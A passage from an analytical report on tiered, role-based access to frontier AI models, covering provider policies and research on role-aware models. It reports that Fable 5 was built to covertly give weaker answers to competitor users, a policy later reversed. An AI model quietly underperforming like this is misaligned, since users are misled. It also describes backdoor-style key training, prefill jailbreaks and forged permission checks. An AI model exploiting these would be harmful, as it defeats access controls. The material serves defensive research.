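Fable 5 launched with one further restriction on people using it to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, a long document about the model's tests and safeguards. According to the card, as quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively than it could, without notifying the user or passing the requests to another model.

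The card listed three possible methods. The first modifies the prompt before it reaches the model. The second uses steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal signals during a forward pass to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The third, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, adjusts the model by training a small number of weights. The last two act inside the model, unlike the classifiers' fallback. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

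Users objected to the secrecy more than to the numbers. A researcher who got a poor answer could not know whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or had been restricted. That uncertainty would undermine any independent test of its abilities. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on wrongly excluded users to complain, which users can't do if they don't know about the restriction.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would receive a reason. Both Fortune and Willison quote the company's statement that "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction itself, which remained. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model agree not to use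 it for frontier AI work, while everybody else could. Unlike in the cases covered by the biology and cybersecurity exemptions, the provider here competes with the users it restricts.

### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's system for cybersecurity, as it stood in May 2026, was a ladder within a single domain. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three access levels:

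| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | standard safeguards | general work and programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | fewer classifier refusals for verified defenders | code review, malware analysis, checking that a patch works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | most permissive behaviour, with stronger verification and account controls | authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses |

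OpenAI illustrates its access levels with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. In the example, a user asks for a working exploit, which a defender might need to test a fix. At the default level, OpenAI's software flags the conversation, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on.

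The user then asks each model to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests ways to check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the live target and tests it on the practice server. Even approved defenders at the middle level cannot get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

OpenAI creates the second level largely by relaxing the first level's classifiers, and the third through training. It says that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and doesn't expect it to do better on every evaluation. The three levels therefore differ in which requests the system fulfills and hardly at all in the model's abilities, so even the model that serves default users can write the exploit.

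Testing the live website is lawful if its owner has agreed and may be a crime otherwise, but a login that establishes the user's identity and profession doesn't show whether the owner has agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. For an agent that carries out attacks itself, a provider could adapt the permission tokens described earlier so that the agent's network tools can contact only addresses that the customer has proved it controls. This wouldn't stop a user from copying the exploit and running it elsewhere.

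### Deciding who qualifies

Both companies practise what policy researchers call differential access, controlling who can use a powerful cyber capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. A developer has three broad options, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

For a low-risk capability, an AI company can promote access by releasing the model openly, subsidising its use or helping defenders adopt it. For a medium-risk capability, it can manage access with identity checks and graded permissions, as Trusted Access for Cyber does. For the most dangerous capabilities, it can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few closely monitored defenders. Project Glasswing began close to denial by default, when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a small group.

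Under a managed scheme, the developer has to rank defenders as well as capabilities. Proposals usually rank organisations by how securely they could handle the model and how many other people depend on them. The makers of major operating systems might get nearly unrestricted access. Smaller security companies and independent researchers might be allowed to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would get the model with its ordinary safeguards.

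This ranking favours organisations that are already well protected. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are frequent targets, but few have the staff to use an advanced model safely or complete a demanding application for access. Developers can help them indirectly by giving priority to the companies that supply their software and security services. But if a developer is too strict, it may leave most defenders with weaker tools than attackers who have stolen a model or adapted an open one.

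A government or developer could also help weaker organisations without giving them the capability. It could use the model to attack a utility's systems, with the utility's consent, and then give the utility a list of weaknesses to repair. This is closer to least privilege than any of the access levels above, because the utility needs only the list, not the ability to produce it. It would be slower and more expensive, since the operator has to staff the service and take responsibility for what the model does.

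### Checking a credential

Once a provider has decided who qualifies, it has to match content to credentials. Wybitul gives the most explicit plan for this. Subject experts would first break a dangerous activity into separate pieces of knowledge. For handling a dangerous pathogen, these might be how to obtain, grow and purify it, and how to use specialised equipment. The experts would then judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful purposes, place it in a risk category, and choose a credential for that category. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it lists both controlled compounds and their precursors.

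When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it, either with an outside filter or, in a design Wybitul has not tested, by checking which specialised module the model activates. If the answer falls in a restricted category, the system looks up the user's credentials. A user without the right credential might get a refusal that names it. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the answer through and keep a more detailed log. It could instead refuse uncertain categories by default, which makes it harder to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

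Wybitul distinguishes two ways to introduce such a scheme. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal they would have had anyway or complete a check and get an answer. The exemptions from Fable 5's safeguards work this way. If the provider also asks for credentials where it used to answer freely, some legitimate users are worse off, and the provider has to show that the added safety justifies the inconvenience.

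His estimate that 0.85% of queries would face added friction is for the second case. He used a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from free and Pro users of Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. He added up the shares of topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "virus", "microb" or "patho", excluding those with fragments such as "nutri" or "agric". The same approach gave 2.98% for biology as a whole.

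He treats 0.85% as an upper limit because a real system would require credentials much more selectively. That may hold for consumers, but the dataset leaves out business customers and developers who use the API, and professional biologists could well be more common among them. The method also relies on topic descriptions, so it would miss a conversation about farming that turned to an animal virus. The figure isn't directly comparable to Fable 5's fallback rate of up to 5%, because Anthropic counted every session with at least one flagged request and its classifiers also covered cybersecurity and chemistry.

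Credential checks can exclude people who deserve access and admit impostors. A competent researcher may work outside any institution, or in a country that issues no equivalent biosafety certificate. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing such cases by hand. Manual review is fairer than automatic refusal, but it takes time, and the reviewer has to judge unfamiliar evidence that an impostor could also supply.

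They also admit some people who shouldn't have access. An approved account is worth stealing because it comes with its owner's permissions, and no classifier can detect that a different person is typing. OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security from June 1, 2026. Organisations could instead attest that their staff log in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a security key. In phishing, an attacker tricks someone into entering their password on a fake page. A security key works only with the genuine site, so a fake page can't collect anything reusable.

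This deals with the most common way of stealing an account, but not with a dishonest employee or malicious software on an approved user's computer. The safeguards that remain for verified users limit the damage in those cases. Role-based sessions would also limit it if defenders could switch off their extra permissions during ordinary work.

### When nationality became an access rule

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed its own access rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an export-control order on June 12 barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

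The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared people could circumvent the models' security guardrails. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By that account, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models, because a jailbreak adds little danger if other models already offer what it unlocks.

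Nationality was thus the legal criterion for access, but Anthropic couldn't filter users by it. The company had never recorded users' nationality and had no reliable way to check it in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It hosted the models itself, so it could revoke all access within hours.

Asking for passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people reach a model through their employer's software. An American company might have built Fable 5 into an internal tool that its foreign staff and contractors also use. Anthropic would see only requests from the company's account. Like Hardy's compiler, the tool has rights that some of its users lack, and only the company can tell who is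 behind each request.

Nationality is also a poor substitute for a role because it has no bearing on what a person's job requires. The order would have excluded a vetted foreign virologist and admitted any American who wanted to misuse the model. The government might accept both errors because export controls are meant to keep a technology from foreign states, but the errors still make the rule a bad way to enforce least privilege.

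The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed specifically to address access by foreign nationals.

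The episode also raised the question of who should choose the approved customers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In Lampson's terms, this is a dispute about who owns the access matrix. A company that fills it in alone may favour its commercial interests, while a government may favour its political ones. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit favouritism by either.

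### What providers keep about their users

A provider must know more about its users to give them access by role, and it usually has to keep what they write to enforce the limits. Anthropic introduced a rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it would store all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. The records help Anthropic find attacks spread across many requests, which a classifier that checks a single conversation can miss. They also help it find harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly flagged.

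Some customers may be unable to accept mandatory data retention. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* notes that paying users of earlier Claude models could opt out of retention, and that regulated industries require that option. A hospital could therefore have to use a weaker model even if none of its requests would trigger a classifier.

Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. These risks are greatest for the users a tiered system is meant to serve, because a verified vaccine researcher's questions may reveal unpublished work, and a security team's may describe flaws it has not yet fixed. Outside parties may also get information about users. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the US commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to inform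 the government of "any malicious activity". Security research often looks like an attack, so it matters a great deal who decides whether an ambiguous request is malicious.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and it planned to introduce this to business customers in stages from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic presumably can't search their past traffic for attacks that only become apparent across several requests.

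## Can a model be trained to answer according to the user's role?

Anthropic and OpenAI enforce much of their tiered access with classifiers outside the model. A provider can also train the model itself to take a user's permissions into account, without removing any of its weights. An ordinary language model gives each possible answer y a probability that depends only on the prompt x, written P(y | x). A role-aware model uses P(y | x, r), where r is a credential or a label for the user's role. If the training works, the model answers a virology question helpfully when r identifies the user as a member of the virology laboratory, and refuses when r identifies the user as a member of the security team.

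A role-conditioned refusal is one that depends on what the user may access (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025, *Role-Conditioned Refusals*). The model usually receives the user's role as a few extra words in its prompt. It has to learn what those words permit, and it can get this wrong.

### Training a model to recognise a key

SudoLM (Liu et al., 2024) is an early version of this idea. The model should answer privileged questions only when the prompt contains a secret key of ten random tokens, which are very unlikely to appear together in ordinary text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 such keys.

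SudoLM adapts an attack called a backdoor, in which someone secretly trains a model to behave differently whenever a trigger phrase appears. In SudoLM, the model's owner installs the backdoor and gives the trigger to authorised users, who put it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation.

The training data pair each question with a preferred reply and a rejected one. For privileged questions, the key reverses the preference:

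| Training example | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question with the key | detailed answer | refusal |
| Medical question without the key | refusal | detailed answer |
| Ordinary question without the key | detailed answer | refusal |

Liu and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard way to make a model favour one reply over another. For a privileged question x with the key λ, the model tries to minimise

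loss = −log σ( β log [f(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x)] − β log [f(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x)] )

Here f is the model in training, f_ref is a frozen copy of it made before this training, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the rejected one. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The two models are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred reply four times as likely as before and the rejected reply a quarter as likely. With β = 1, the expression inside σ becomes log 16, σ gives 16/17, and the loss falls to about 0.06.

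The loss depends only on how likely the model is to give each reply in each context. Forgetting medical knowledge does not lower the loss, and the model needs that knowledge to produce the replies in the examples with the key.

### How well SudoLM works

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM on two kinds of privileged knowledge. The first was medicine, for which they used about 7,320 patient questions with doctors' replies from an online forum and kept a fifth for testing. The second was facts about 200 fictional authors from TOFU, a dataset made for unlearning research that has 20 questions and answers about each author. They taught the models about all the authors, then restricted access to the facts about 10% of them.

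The results for Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SudoLM with key | SudoLM without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, scored by GPT-4 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 | refusal |
| Answers about invented authors, overlap with the correct text (0 to 1) | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.976 | refusal |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects, after medical training (%) | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |

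Authorised users therefore get answers about as good as an unrestricted model's. General ability falls slightly, but most of the drop on MMLU also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning.

The "refusal" scores in the last column overstate how well the models refuse, because they also count questions the model was right to answer. Llama 3 chose correctly between answering and refusing on 99.80% of the medical test and 94.75% of the author test. But most questions in the author test were about unprotected authors, so a model that answered everything could score over 90%. The published figures imply that the test had 400 questions about protected authors without the key, and that Llama 3 answered about 43 of them (11%), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 69, and the 13-billion version only about 5. The same calculation for the medical test implies that Llama 3 answered one in every 200 questions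 asked without the key.

The two tests may differ because the boundary is easier to recognise in one than in the other. Medical questions look different from most other questions, while protected authors differ from unprotected ones mainly in name. A provider that wanted to separate basic from advanced virology would face a problem closer to the author test.

Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length, and report that the models refused every privileged question. This result is hard to reconcile with the leaks that occurred without any key. The test also doesn't show how a model would treat a key with nine correct tokens, because random keys almost never match that many.

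Nobody is likely to guess the key, but an authorised user could share it or an attacker could steal it. Every authorised user has the same key, so the provider can't cancel it for one person without replacing it for everyone, which means retraining the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed key is inflexible and that a single key gives only two levels of access. The virology laboratory and the security team would need different keys, and the model would have to learn which domains each key unlocks.

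### Keeping the credential away from the user

*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, deals with the shared key. Users log in normally and never see the signal that identifies them to the model. After login, a small language model rewords each question slightly differently for experts than for laypeople, and the main model learns to recognise the difference.

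To create the two styles, Saha and colleagues randomly divide the less common words, or pieces of words, into an expert group and a lay group. Both styles can use the most common words. When the small model writes for an expert, the software subtracts 10 from the score of every word in the lay group, which makes each of those words about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. In one rewritten question, the expert's version uses the word "essential" where the layperson's uses "necessary". A layperson gains nothing by copying an expert's wording, because the software rewrites the question again in the lay style.

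Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer medical and legal questions for experts and refuse them for laypeople, then tested it on datasets it had not trained on. It refused every layperson's question from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Another version, fine-tuned on questions in their original wording, refused only 1% of them. The stricter version also refused some experts, answering only 84.8% of their questions from a legal dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, refused just 63.8% of laypeople's MedQA questions.

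They also tried an attack that inserts the opening of a helpful answer into the conversation, as though the model had already begun to reply, and asks it to continue. This worked at most 0.6% of the time on GPT-4o, but between 23% and 44% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the length of the opening. When they repeated one version of the attack on GPT-4o with questions in the expert style, its success rate rose from 0.4% to 93.3%, so GPT-4o had clearly learned to rely on the hidden signal. Saha and colleagues accept that their method adds no protection against someone who steals an expert's login, because that person gets the expert style too.

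### Making the model write out the check

SudoLM and sudoLLM distinguish two groups of users. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles many permissions by making the model compare them in writing before it answers.

The provider's software lists the user's permission labels in the system prompt. Documents and tools have labels too, and the model learns which label each type of question needs. The model should answer only when the user's labels (C_u) include every label the request needs (C_req), or C_req ⊆ C_u.

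Before replying, the model writes down which labels the request needs, which labels the user has and whether they match. If X is the full input, T this written check and Y the reply, then

P(Y, T | X) = P(T | X) · P(Y | X, T)

The model produces the check from the input, then the reply from both the input and the check. It learns to predict the check and reply as a single sequence, so training needs no special objective.

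Li and colleagues create three types of training example. In the first, the user has the required labels and the model answers. In the second, the user has some labels but not the right ones. In the third, the user has only a "public" label. The model learns to refuse in the last two cases. Without the second type, a model could learn to answer anyone who has any label.

One of their tests is close to this report's running example. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and Li and colleagues gave each field its own label. When users had the right label, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 67.8% correctly, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The drop in accuracy was larger on MMLU, where they used 57 subjects as labels and the model scored 62.9%, compared with 69.5%. Across the datasets, the trained models refused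 nearly all requests from users with the wrong labels or none.

They then attacked the WMDP models with prompts that impose an unusual writing style, persuasive rewrites by GPT-4o, and prompts that another model refined after each failure. At most 0.27% of these attacks succeeded for users with the wrong labels. For users with no labels, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed to refuse 6.5% of plain requests and up to 9.1% of attacks. Li and colleagues counted any reply without the word "Sorry" as a success for the attacker, so these rates don't measure how often attackers got useful answers.

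Their version of SudoLM failed to refuse 79% to 100% of plain requests from users with the wrong labels. The comparison is a little unfair because they gave SudoLM permission labels instead of the single secret key that Liu and colleagues designed it for, but it suggests that a provider with several roles needs to train on examples of users with the wrong labels.

The written check also affects the reply, which is not always true of a model's written reasoning. When Li and colleagues inserted contradictions into authorised requests, for example by making the check conclude that the permissions did not match, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. If the model relies on the check as heavily as this experiment suggests, an attacker could get a restricted answer by inserting a false conclusion that the permissions match, so the provider has to stop users from writing any part of the check.

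### The same question from two customers

Suppose the virology laboratory and the security team both ask which features of a viral surface protein human antibodies recognise. A model trained in this way would handle the two requests as follows:

| Step | Virology laboratory | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| Labels added after login | general, virology | general, cybersecurity |
| Label the question needs | virology | virology |
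| Model's comparison | user has it | user lacks it |
| Reply | explains the features | refuses |

The same weights process both requests, and they encode the answer in both cases. The only difference in the input is one label.

If someone on the security team asks for a program that marks where antibodies are likely to bind on a protein, the model might classify this as a programming question that needs only a cybersecurity label. It would then correctly match that label to the user's and write the program, including the virology. Writing out the check makes this mistake easier to spot in the logs, but the model still has to judge what the request is about, and external classifiers also fail at that step.

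Even the laboratory's request differs from the training examples that Li and colleagues describe, in which an authorised user has exactly the labels the request needs. The laboratory has one extra label, as most real employees would, and the consultant who works for both teams has two. The model will probably handle this, but a provider should test it before relying on it.

New labels are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues add each label to the model's vocabulary as a new token, and they don't report a separate test of labels or roles that were absent from training. The provider can move a virologist from one existing role to another immediately by changing a line in the system prompt, but adding a new kind of permission, such as one for nuclear physics, requires more fine-tuning on examples with the new label.

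### How mistakes increase with the number of rules

Companies also want role-aware models to handle ordinary confidential information, such as salaries, and most tests use that setting. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar) calls this skill "sensitivity awareness" and provides a simulated company for measuring it.

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, fine-tuned models for imaginary companies with 20 roles, in which managers inherit the permissions of the people below them. One of their better models for writing answers directly, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, got these results on data made for the test:

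| Person making a forbidden request | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Someone with a role from outside the company | 95% |
| Someone with a real role that lacks permission | 69% |
| Someone whose role label is garbled | 51% |

The model also refused 5% of permitted requests. It made the correct decision 84% of the time on new instructions, compared with 86% on rewordings of instructions from training. It usually recognised outsiders, but it often let one employee see what belonged to another, which is the main thing a role-based system is supposed to prevent.

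Almheiri and colleagues also added false claims to forbidden requests, such as a statement that the user was the CEO. A smaller Llama model that only had to grant or deny access resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after training on similar examples. The login system, which is separate from the model, had already supplied the user's real role, so the model sometimes acted on the user's false claim instead.

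Databases allow a more exact test. Klisura and colleagues defined four roles for each database in Spider and BIRD, two collections of databases and questions. Some roles could see only certain tables, and others only certain columns. The model had to turn a question into a database query if the role permitted it, and refuse otherwise.

They compared three designs. In the first, a single model received the rules in its prompt and made the decision. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on examples from Spider. They scored each design with F1, which is 1 if the model refuses every forbidden request and no permitted ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored:

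| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| One model with the rules in its prompt | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Separate writer and checker | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Model fine-tuned on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning worked best on databases similar to those in the training data but transferred poorly to others. The checker was more consistent, perhaps because it could read the table and column names in a finished query instead of having to infer them from the question. All three designs did worse with longer rules. On BIRD, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for a writer and checker based on GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral.

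Models do even worse when several permissions apply at once. In a test based on 40 kinds of workplace permission, models that had not been trained for the task had to choose between full access, partial access and rejection. GPT-4.1 had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.86 for the three choices when one permission applied, but between 0.25 and 0.27 when five did. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar drop.

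Weak reasoning probably isn't the only cause of those lowest scores, since guessing at random among three equally common choices would score about 0.33. Models chose "partial" too often, and a language model had written most of the test's questions and answers, though experts reviewed and corrected some of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may handle five permissions much better. Still, the trend suggests that it is risky for a provider to rely on a long list of rules in the prompt.

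### Role training behind an external check

Role training is attractive mainly because it is cheap. For all of their experiments, Saha and colleagues spent about $1,700 on commercial models and used 100 hours of computing on their own chips. A provider could repeat the training whenever its roles changed, which it could not do if each role needed a new model trained from scratch. Training can also draw distinctions as fine as individual documents or columns of a table, which most providers would not want to build into separate models.

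But the model's decision is still learned and sometimes wrong, and how often it is wrong depends on the model, the topic and the wording of the request. All the restricted knowledge also stays in the weights, so role training alone offers little protection against customers who can fine-tune the model.

Most of its defenders make the more modest claim that it adds protection alongside other controls. Klisura and colleagues conclude that models need external checks as well as their own awareness of permissions, and Saha and colleagues present sudoLLM as an additional layer of security. This argument is good when customers can only send prompts. Suppose a filter misses 5% of forbidden requests and the model wrongly answers 2% of those it receives. If the two fail independently, only 0.1% of forbidden requests get an answer. In practice, a cleverly disguised request might get past both, and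 in the worst case the second layer adds nothing.

The layers may still fail on different requests. A small filter might not be able to decode a question written in cipher, but the model has to decode it to answer, and could then detect that the user lacks permission. A persuasive prompt may get past the model but have no effect on a program that checks the user's permissions against a list.

How much the provider should rely on the model therefore depends on what it is protecting. Klisura and colleagues graded their test with an ordinary program that compared each query's tables and columns with the user's permissions. A company that can run such a program should let it make the final decision, and use role training mainly so that the assistant can explain a restriction instead of producing queries that fail. No equivalent program exists for virology knowledge in the weights. There, the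 provider has to combine a filter with the model, both of which can fail, and it should measure how often the same request gets past both.

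## Can a trained model's computation be narrowed for each request?

A role-trained model can still compute a restricted answer, even though it has learned not to output it. In January 2026, Rauba and colleagues introduced "least-privilege language models", which are meant to restrict the computation itself by applying the security principle of least privilege to the forward pass. A request's privilege is defined as the internal computation that the model can reach while answering it. The provider lowers that privilege by running a reduced version of the same weights.

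One of their reasons is that attackers can keep trying. If a restricted answer appears with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, that is about 63%. Filters and refusals only make p smaller. If the model can't do the necessary computation, extra attempts shouldn't help.

### Signals, allocator and enforcer

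The scheme has three layers. A monitor gathers signals about the request, such as its text or the user's location. An allocator uses those signals to choose a level g, and an enforcer runs the model at that level. The provider can therefore change its policy by rewriting the allocator, without retraining the model.

For the virology laboratory, the login software could supply the user's role as the signal. The allocator would look up the setting for that role and apply it to everything the user asks. It would not have to determine whether each question was about virology, which filters and role-trained models must do.

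However, Rauba and colleagues didn't test this. Their allocators receive only the prompt and use it to estimate how difficult the question is. The experiments therefore mostly test the enforcer, and provide little evidence of how well the whole scheme would separate users.

### How the enforcer limits a layer

A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix W. The enforcer replaces W with the product of two matrices, B and A, where B has as many columns as A has rows. That number is the maximum rank. At level g, the enforcer keeps only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

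W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here b₁ is the first column of B, a₁ is the first row of A, and so on. Each term has rank one because its output is always a multiple of a single column of B.

Suppose W has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). One factorization is W = BA, where B has the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), and A has the rows (4, 4) and (1, −1). Multiplying the first column of B by the first row of A gives a matrix with the rows (4, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying the second column by the second row gives a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sum of these two matrices is W.

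| Input | Output at g = 2 | Output at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (18, 14) | (16, 16) |
| (1, 3) | (14, 18) | (16, 16) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

At g = 1, the layer passes on only the sum of its two inputs, so no prompt can make it pass on the difference between them until the provider raises g.

That guarantee covers only one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to its input. The difference can therefore bypass the restricted layer, and a later layer may still use it. The model loses only what the restricted layer would have computed from the difference.

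The levels are also nested only within each layer. As long as the rows of A are independent, any output a layer can produce at level g is also possible at g + 1. But changing g in one layer changes the inputs to the next, so a model that answers a question correctly at g = 50 may get it wrong at g = 60. A provider would need to test every level it planned to use.

### Why training uses a random level

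The nested layers began as a way to save computing power. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar) reports that one adapted model could answer with half as many operations, losing 5 percentage points of accuracy.

To adapt an existing model, Rauba and colleagues first factor its matrices with singular value decomposition, which orders the rank-one terms from largest to smallest. Dropping the later terms at this stage degrades the model's predictions severely and unevenly, because ordinary training tuned all the terms to work together.

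They therefore fine-tune the factored model. At each step, they run the same text once at full rank and once at a lower level g chosen at random. The full-rank run preserves the complete model, and the random one gradually makes all the lower levels usable. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has a maximum rank of 896 in these experiments, so running every level at every step would be far too slow.

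The training combines the two losses as follows:

total loss = e^(−s_max) L(max) + s_max + e^(−s_g) L(g) + s_g

L(max) and L(g) are the losses at full rank and at level g, and the model learns a number s for each level. For a given loss L, the total is smallest when s = log L, which makes the weight e^(−s) equal to 1/L. If the full-rank loss is 2 and the lower-rank loss is 4, their weights become 1/2 and 1/4, so the weaker level doesn't dominate the total. Without the added s terms, training could bring the total close to zero by making every s very large.

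For their tests on academic subjects, Rauba and colleagues trained on about a billion tokens of general text. This makes the lower levels reliable, but it also teaches every level to predict all of that text as well as possible. If the text includes virology, training tends to put some virology into the first few terms. That helps save computing power, but a provider that wants to restrict virology needs to keep it out of those terms.

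### Brackets and substrings

In one test, Rauba and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, an open model with a maximum rank of 2,048, to say whether the brackets in a string matched correctly. Harder levels used longer and more deeply nested strings. As they lowered the rank, the model kept solving the easy strings but failed on more of the hard ones.

They then compared five allocation policies. Two always used the highest or the lowest rank. A third picked one fixed rank by checking which was just high enough on a separate set of questions. The last two started at the lowest rank and gave the model more when it was uncertain, either one level at a time or by jumping straight to the maximum. These were the results for Pythia-1B on brackets and on a second task, deciding whether a string contains a given substring:

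| Policy | Brackets: accuracy | Brackets: average rank | Substrings: accuracy | Substrings: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always highest | 99% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest | 87% | 128 | 76% | 128 |
| One fixed rank | 91% | 469 | 92% | 597 |
| Raise step by step | 90% | 240 | 89% | 291 |
| Jump to maximum | 90% | 315 | 90% | 859 |

The figures are averages over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. Raising the rank step by step used about half the rank of a fixed setting, but accuracy was slightly lower. Hard questions also needed several forward passes.

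This policy is a sensible way to save rank, but it would control access poorly because it gives the model more capability whenever the model is uncertain. A member of the public would get the most capability on the hardest virology questions. The provider would have to set a maximum rank for each role and let the policy vary the rank only within that limit.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B, another small open model, are more worrying for access control. Cutting its rank by 94%, from 2,048 to 128, removed almost none of its ability. It still scored between 96% and 98% on brackets, substrings and a third task, comparing the lengths of strings. These are simple tasks that the model had trained on, but the results show that a provider can't tell from the rank alone how much capability remains.

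### Suppressing chemistry but not physics

With a single rank setting, each higher level includes everything in the levels below it, so it can't give the virology laboratory and the security team separate capabilities. Rauba and colleagues address this by setting the rank separately in different parts of the model. They adapted three matrices in each of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 blocks, so a capability profile could be a list of 72 ranks, and neither team's list would have to include the other's.

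To see whether this could separate subjects, they reduced one matrix at a time and tested the model on MMLU questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most reductions had no detectable effect. A few clearly lowered accuracy in some subjects but not others.

They then searched for combinations of reductions that would suppress a chosen subject. The search gave each combination a score:

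score = average accuracy on subjects to keep − 2 × average accuracy on subjects to suppress − penalties

The score included a penalty when a subject meant to be kept lost more than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Suppose accuracy starts at 0.45 in every subject, for a score of −0.45. Reducing chemistry accuracy to 0.25 without affecting the other subjects raises the score to −0.05. If physics also falls by 3 points, the penalty is 100 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 2, and the search rejects the combination. The search added up to nine reductions, keeping the eight best combinations at each stage, and then adjusted the ranks in the best final combination.

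Rauba and colleagues report that this suppressed chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, with little damage to the other subjects. The affected matrices were few and scattered, and many combinations worked. This is their best evidence that one set of weights can support profiles that can't be ranked from least to most access.

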